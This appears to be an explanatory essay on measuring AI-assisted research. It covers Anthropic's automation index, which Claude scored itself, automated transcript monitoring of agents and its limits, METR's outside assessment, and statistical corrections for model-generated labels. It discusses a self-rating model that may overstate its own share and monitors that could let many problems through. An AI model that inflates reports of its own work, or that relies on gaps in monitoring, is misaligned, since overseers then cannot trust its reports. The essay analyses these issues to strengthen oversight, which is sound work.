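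The index is circular because Claude judged how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

A different rater could easily change the measured share of AL4 work. More than 64% of tasks were at AL3, just below the boundary, and the difference between "close human direction" and "a person supervising" is a matter of judgement. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share of AL4 work would be about 19%. If it was too strict, the true share would be above 26%. By comparison, the margin of sampling error on 15,000 independent tasks would be only about 0.7 points.

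The trend is harder to attribute to rating errors. In February, the rater placed fewer than 1% of tasks at AL4. If 40% of tasks were at AL3 then, it wrongly promoted at most 2.5% of them to AL4. At the same rate, wrong promotions would account for less than two of August's 26 percentage points. The result could still be misleading if the rater or the records changed. Having two versions of Claude each rate the work from both months could help show whether the rater changed.

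| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Older rater | 0.8% | 18% |
| Newer rater | 2% | 26% |

In this invented example, using the older rater for February and the newer one for August would show a rise of about 25 points. Using the older rater for both months would show a rise of 17 points, and using the newer one for both would show 24. Anthropic can avoid this problem by having one version rate both months, and by rating both again whenever it changes the rater.

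A fixed rater would not correct for changes in the records. Agents that do more of the work probably also write more of the records, and they may describe their own part in detail while a researcher's spoken instructions go unrecorded. Claude's share would then appear to rise faster than it did. Anthropic could check this by asking the people responsible for a random sample of tasks, soon after each task ends, how much direction they gave.

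The same publication's figures on how Anthropic oversees its agents depend even more heavily on automated readers. One system reviews transcripts of the agents' work and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, so the system must read between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week.

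This is partial verification on a huge scale. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no serious problems, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such problems was below about 0.1%. A rate just under that would still allow 50,000 to 100,000 problems a week.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

The first detailed outside check of these trends is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI, but it did not re-rate the tasks in the index.

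METR's staff worked on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and records of AI agents' work, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

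The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain.

Benchmark scores are less vulnerable to circularity than the automation index because most of the tasks have easily verified answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges that relying on such tasks may exaggerate real improvement. The scores also come from Anthropic's own evaluation software, so any errors in that software would affect METR's calculation.

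The two measures are reasonably consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). That is well short of a doubling, so if the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, much of it must come from tasks where Claude assists people. Anthropic's staff told METR the same. The comparison is rough, because the index may not count work in hours and faster research may not raise benchmark scores proportionally.

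Relying on staff opinion would have produced a very different answer. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. Human judgement has its own errors, independent of the model's, and here it was probably less accurate than the benchmarks.

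METR's independence also has limits. It takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. An outside evaluator that analyses its data with Claude may bring back some of the shared blind spots it was meant to avoid. This matters little for calculations that METR's staff can check, but it matters more if a model summarised documents that nobody read in full.

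### What outsiders can publish

METR's access let it find a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which no test of the model could reveal. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded two, though its central estimate was slightly below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

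METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". People had chosen how to present the result, so a more accurate or more independent model judge would not have helped.

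Readers cannot check METR's work in the same way. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a serious reason, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

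Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, a project that McCandlish says is separate from METR's assessment. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index.

The independence of their measurements will depend on how they use that access. Recalculating the index from Claude's ratings would catch little besides arithmetic errors. They could instead draw their own random sample of tasks from February and August, have people rate them without seeing Claude's answers, and publish a table for each month showing how often those ratings matched Claude's. The table would contain no information about how Anthropic trains its models, so the company's reasons for redacting METR's evidence would not apply to it.

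## Correcting model labels with a human-labelled sample

Outside evaluators who rated a random sample of Anthropic's tasks could count Claude's errors in the sample and use them to correct the figure for the whole index. Survey statisticians have long made this kind of correction, which they call the difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it to machine-learning predictions, and to medians and regressions as well as averages.

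### How the correction works

A model labels 30% of 10,000 posts as attacks. People then label a random 400 of the posts without seeing the model's answers, and find that the model wrongly called 9% of them attacks and wrongly cleared another 3%. The model's share is therefore about six points too high, and the corrected share is 30 − 9 + 3 = 24%. In general, with each label written as 1 or 0,

corrected share = (mean model label, all *N* items) + (mean of human label minus model label, *n* audited items).

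Angelopoulos and colleagues call the measured error the rectifier. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

(variance of the human-minus-model difference) / *n* + (variance of the model's labels) / *N*.

In the example, the difference is −1 on 9% of posts, +1 on 3% and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.06², or 0.116. The model's labels have a variance of 0.21, but that term is tiny after dividing by 10,000. The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.8 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would also give 24%, but with a standard error of 2.1 points. It would take about 585 human labels to reach 1.8 points without the model, so the model's 10,000 labels add as much precision as about 185 more human labels would.

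The size of the model's bias doesn't affect this gain. If a model scores every essay exactly two points too high, the difference between the human and model scores never varies, so a few human scores would correct it perfectly. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) shows that the uncertainty from the human sample depends on how much this difference varies.

If the difference varies more than the human labels do, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the model. This happens easily when the property is rare. If 5% of posts are threats, and the model wrongly flags 6% of all posts and misses threats in another 2%, the corrected share has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the model's labels by a number λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it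 to 1 gives the plain correction. The best value for the threats is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 1.0. For the attacks it is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error from 1.8 to 1.5 and makes the model's labels worth about 365 human ones instead of 185.

The correction works even if the model is inaccurate or labels its own outputs, because independent human labels measure its errors, including any bias towards its own outputs. But the people must label a random sample, and the model must not have learned from their labels. Revising the prompt to fit the 400 human labels would make the correction too small, because the same labels would be used both to tune the prompt and to measure the model's errors. The same could happen if the human labels come from a published dataset that was part of the model's training data.

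### Auditors who have seen the model's labels

The correction also fails if the human labels aren't independent of the model's. Suppose the auditors of the same 400 posts see the model's labels first, anchor on them, and miss half of its errors.

| | Independent auditors | Anchored auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Posts recorded as wrongly labelled attacks | 9% | 4.5% |
| Posts recorded as wrongly cleared | 3% | 1.5% |
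| Corrected share of attacks | 24% | 27% |
| Standard error | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% interval | 20.5% to 27.5% | 24.5% to 29.5% |
| Apparent worth of the model's labels | 185 human labels | 770 human labels |

If the true share is 24%, the anchored interval excludes it. Anchoring also makes the estimate look more precise, because the human-minus-model difference varies less when auditors agree with the model more often. In repeated audits of this kind, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true share only about 36% of the time. Auditing more posts makes this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value. With 1,600 anchored labels, the interval would typically run from 25.5% to 28.5%. If the auditors accepted every model label, the estimate would stay at 30%, with a standard error of less than half a percentage point.

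The researchers could not tell from these numbers that the auditors were not independent. Independent auditors would produce exactly the same numbers if the true share were 27% and the model made half as many errors. The correction depends on independent human labels but cannot show whether the labels are independent, so researchers have to know how the auditors worked.

### Comparing groups

Most studies compare groups, and correcting for the model's average error does not fix a comparison. In the earlier example of two parties whose candidates attack opponents equally often, the model's labels gave 21.0% for party A and 26.6% for party B. These figures are 3.8 points too high on average. Subtracting 3.8 points from each gives 17.2% and 22.8%, which leaves the false gap of 5.6 points unchanged.

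The researchers need a separate correction for each party. If people label 200 posts from each, they will find on average that the model's estimate is 1 point too high for party A and 6.6 points too high for party B. Subtracting these errors brings both estimates to 20%. The correction raises the standard error of the gap between the parties from 1.3 points to 3.4, compared with 4.0 from the human labels alone.

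Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes such corrections within a regression. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, restate its central formula, which gives every item a corrected label:

corrected label = *g* + (*R* / *π*)(*H* − *g*).

Here *g* is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other facts about the item. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, *π* is the item's chance of being audited, and *H* is the human label. With 400 audits among 10,000 posts, *π* is 0.04. A post with a prediction of 0.7 keeps that value if nobody audits it. If a person audits it and says it is not an attack, its corrected label is 0.7 + 25 × (0 − 0.7), or −16.8. If the person says it is an attack, the corrected label is 8.2. These values make no sense for a single post,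 but they average out correctly because each audited post stands in for 25 posts.

The researchers then run their regression on the corrected labels as if they were ordinary data. They can audit a larger share of some kinds of post than others, as long as they know each post's chance of selection and no post has a chance of zero. A poor prediction makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. To avoid using a post's own label to predict that label, they split the audited posts into batches and predict each batch's labels using only the other batches.

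Researchers can also learn how the model's bias depends on features of the text and subtract it from each label. If a model overstates the rate of attacks by 12 percentage points among sarcastic posts and by 2 points among the rest, they would subtract 0.12 from the labels of sarcastic posts and 0.02 from the others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes this method. It again relies on the human-labelled items being similar to the rest.

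Researchers can miss a difference in error rates if they don't know which groups to separate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of regularities in online conversations, concludes that correcting for a model's validated error rates does not fix errors that vary with the structure of the conversation. It recommends drawing the human sample from each part of that structure and using the model's labels only to decide which comments people should read.

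When the model's labels define the groups being compared, as in Farahat's study of remote jobs and pay, the human-labelled sample has to include enough of the cases the model missed. About 13% of the postings were for remote jobs and the model missed 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 contains only about 18 missed postings, spread over ten subgroups. The precision of the corrected pay gap depends on those few postings. Farahat therefore audits postings labelled remote and postings labelled not remote within each subgroup. The auditors must not know the pay, because it could influence whether they count a job as remote.

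*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) is a good example of how to correct scores when comparing AI models. A program extracted the models' answers from their replies and sometimes got them wrong. The researchers had people check a sample, then used the checks to correct the scores separately for each combination of model, task and test format. Two people labelled 160 of the checked answers and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. The same design would remove the advantage a model gets from being judged by a related model, provided the people checking don't rely on that judge.

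### Repairing a flawed audit

Chew and Williams point out that if the human labels are biased, the correction will be biased too. They propose having an expert relabel a random part of the audit sample after ordinary coders have labelled it. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's.

This could make the anchored audit usable if the expert doesn't see the earlier labels. Suppose the expert relabels 100 of the 400 posts and finds that the coders left 4.5% wrongly marked as attacks and 1.5% wrongly cleared. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate from 27% to 24%. The standard error rises to about 2.7 points, but it would be 3.4 if the researchers discarded the coders' labels and corrected the model with only the expert's 100. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia discussions, Chew and Williams's method reduced the typical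 error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels, when the coders' labels were informative.

Many teams send an expert only the items on which two coders disagree. That would not have helped here, because coders who both follow the model agree on its errors. Chew and Williams allow the expert to see more of the disagreements, but they require that items on which the coders agree also have some chance of selection. They also assume that the expert is right, but an expert who has seen the model's labels could be influenced by them too.

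### Choosing which items people label

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduced confidence-driven inference, which sends people more of the items that the model probably got wrong. The model labels each text and outputs a probability that the label is correct. As human labels come in, a second program learns to predict the model's errors from these probabilities. Each text's chance of human labelling is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error. The method then weights each human label to offset this uneven sampling, and sets λ, which controls how much the model's labels count, to minimise the final estimate's error.

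If the model errs on 4% of one half of the posts and 20% of the other half, this rule would split 400 human labels into about 124 and 276. This would improve precision as much as adding roughly 60 human labels. Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on the politeness of online requests, stances on global warming and political bias in the media. In each case, it needed over 25% fewer human labels than the alternatives they compared, and its intervals contained the full-data result about as often as they should.

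Language models' stated confidence is often unreliable, as researchers found with literature screening. Using it to choose which items people label can waste human labels, but it does not bias the estimate in large samples, because the weights depend on each item's known chance of selection. The estimate can be biased if people label only the items the model is least confident about, since the rest then have no chance of selection.

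Researchers also lose information by reducing the model's output to a yes or no. A post with a 51% predicted probability of being an attack gets the same label as one with 99%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that keeping the probabilities can make the corrected regression more precise with the same human labels.

Auditing until the result looks convincing makes false positives more likely, because an ordinary 95% interval assumes that researchers fixed the size of the audit in advance. If they check after every 80 labels and stop as soon as the result is significant, five checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid whenever researchers stop. To plan an audit of fixed size, researchers can use the R software that accompanies *Power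 Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists free packages for making the corrections, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

### Whether a model can replace an annotator

For researchers deciding whether they need human annotators at all, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a test of whether using the model is at least as good as recruiting another person, given the model's lower cost. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

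The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person match the remaining people on each item. Suppose that on 100 posts the model matches the others better than Ann does on 10, worse on 14 and equally well on 76, which puts it four points behind. Because the model is cheaper, the researchers allow it to be slightly worse, by a margin they choose. With a margin of 15 points, the model is significantly within it and "wins" against Ann, but with a margin of 10 points the evidence is too weak. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after an adjustment for making several comparisons. If the other annotators' results were the same as Ann's, the model would pass with the 15-point margin and fail with the 10-point margin, so researchers should fix the margin before they see the labels.

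Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one prompt. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws panels of human labels, replaces one label on each item with the model's, and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than an allowed amount. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

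Passing either test doesn't mean that a comparison based on the model's labels will be correct, because the model's errors may still differ between the groups being compared. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Hacking* that models that passed the alternative annotator test could still lead to wrong conclusions. Anchored human labels can also help an unsuitable model pass. The test is more useful for deciding whether to add a model to a team of annotators than for deciding whether to trust a finding.

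### How the corrections perform

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. The methods differed in how they selected items for people to label, how they selected the model, and whether they used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or used them to correct for the model's errors.

| Labels used | False positives |
|---|---|
| Model labels, alone or mixed with human labels, without correction | 30–38% |
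| 100 human labels alone | about 10% |
| 100 human labels and model labels, with confidence-driven inference | about 5% |

Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones hardly helps, because the errors in the thousands of other labels remain. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false positives. How the researchers chose items for people to label made little difference. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the overall risk of a wrong conclusion by about four percentage points.

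The corrections missed or reversed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixtures did. The mixtures found more real differences partly because they treated thousands of unreliable labels as exact, which also caused their false positives. Corrected intervals are wider because they include the uncertainty in those labels. If party B attacked opponents ten points more often than party A, a correction would detect this about 35% of the time with 100 human labels and about 85% of the time with 400.

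A more serious challenge to the corrections is that 1,000 human labels alone did better, on average, than any method that also used a model. Using only these labels reduced the overall risk to about 20%. Baumann and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize human labels over sophisticated models. They also say that human labels alone often protect best against false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the lower false-positive rate they report for confidence-driven inference with 100 labels.

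The comparison may also understate how much corrections can help in a large study. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed theirs for cases where unlabelled items far outnumber labelled ones. Baumann and colleagues used published datasets, many with a few thousand texts or fewer, and let the human sample make up as much as 70% of a dataset. With the error rates of the first example and the best λ, the model's labels reduce the standard error by 28% when people have labelled 400 of 10,000 posts, but by only about 10% when they have labelled 1,000 of 1,600. A poor choice of λ could easily erase a gain that small.

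A team with 1,600 posts and time to label 1,000 should therefore probably do without the model, while a team with a million posts has more to gain from it, especially if the model is accurate and the comparison involves small groups. Either team should report the result from its human labels alone next to the corrected result. The two should agree within their margins of error, and a large gap suggests a mistake in the sampling or the weights.

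### What no estimator repairs

All these methods estimate an average over the items from which people drew the audit sample. Suppose 2,400 of the 10,000 posts are attacks, and a content filter blocks 500 posts, including 400 attacks. An audit of the remaining posts will give the correct share of attacks among them, 21%, but the share in the full collection is 24%. The researchers can solve this by keeping the blocked posts on the list with any placeholder label, such as "not an attack", and having people audit them like the rest. They cannot correct for posts that a platform deleted before collection or essays that a screen rejected before the audit.

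A correction also cannot repair a badly chosen category, as the simulation with an incomplete codebook showed. If the codebook counts criticism of a policy as an attack on a person, careful auditors will label it that way, and more human labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong quantity.

On some questions, people disagree because their views differ, even though nobody has made a mistake. For such tasks, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one that a chosen procedure for settling disagreements would produce. This makes the target clear, but a different procedure could produce a different label. If half of readers find 30% of posts offensive and the other half find 10% offensive, a corrected average of 20% doesn't match either group's rate.

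*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimates the views of demographic groups separately, and collects more human labels from the groups whose answers the model predicts badly. This made the estimates for those groups more accurate in tests on politeness ratings, offensiveness ratings and artificial data. Researchers who use the method still have to decide which groups to distinguish and whom to recruit from each. If three people label all 400 posts, the standard error accounts for the choice of posts but not the choice of people. Three stricter people might have given an estimate of 28% with an equally narrow interval.
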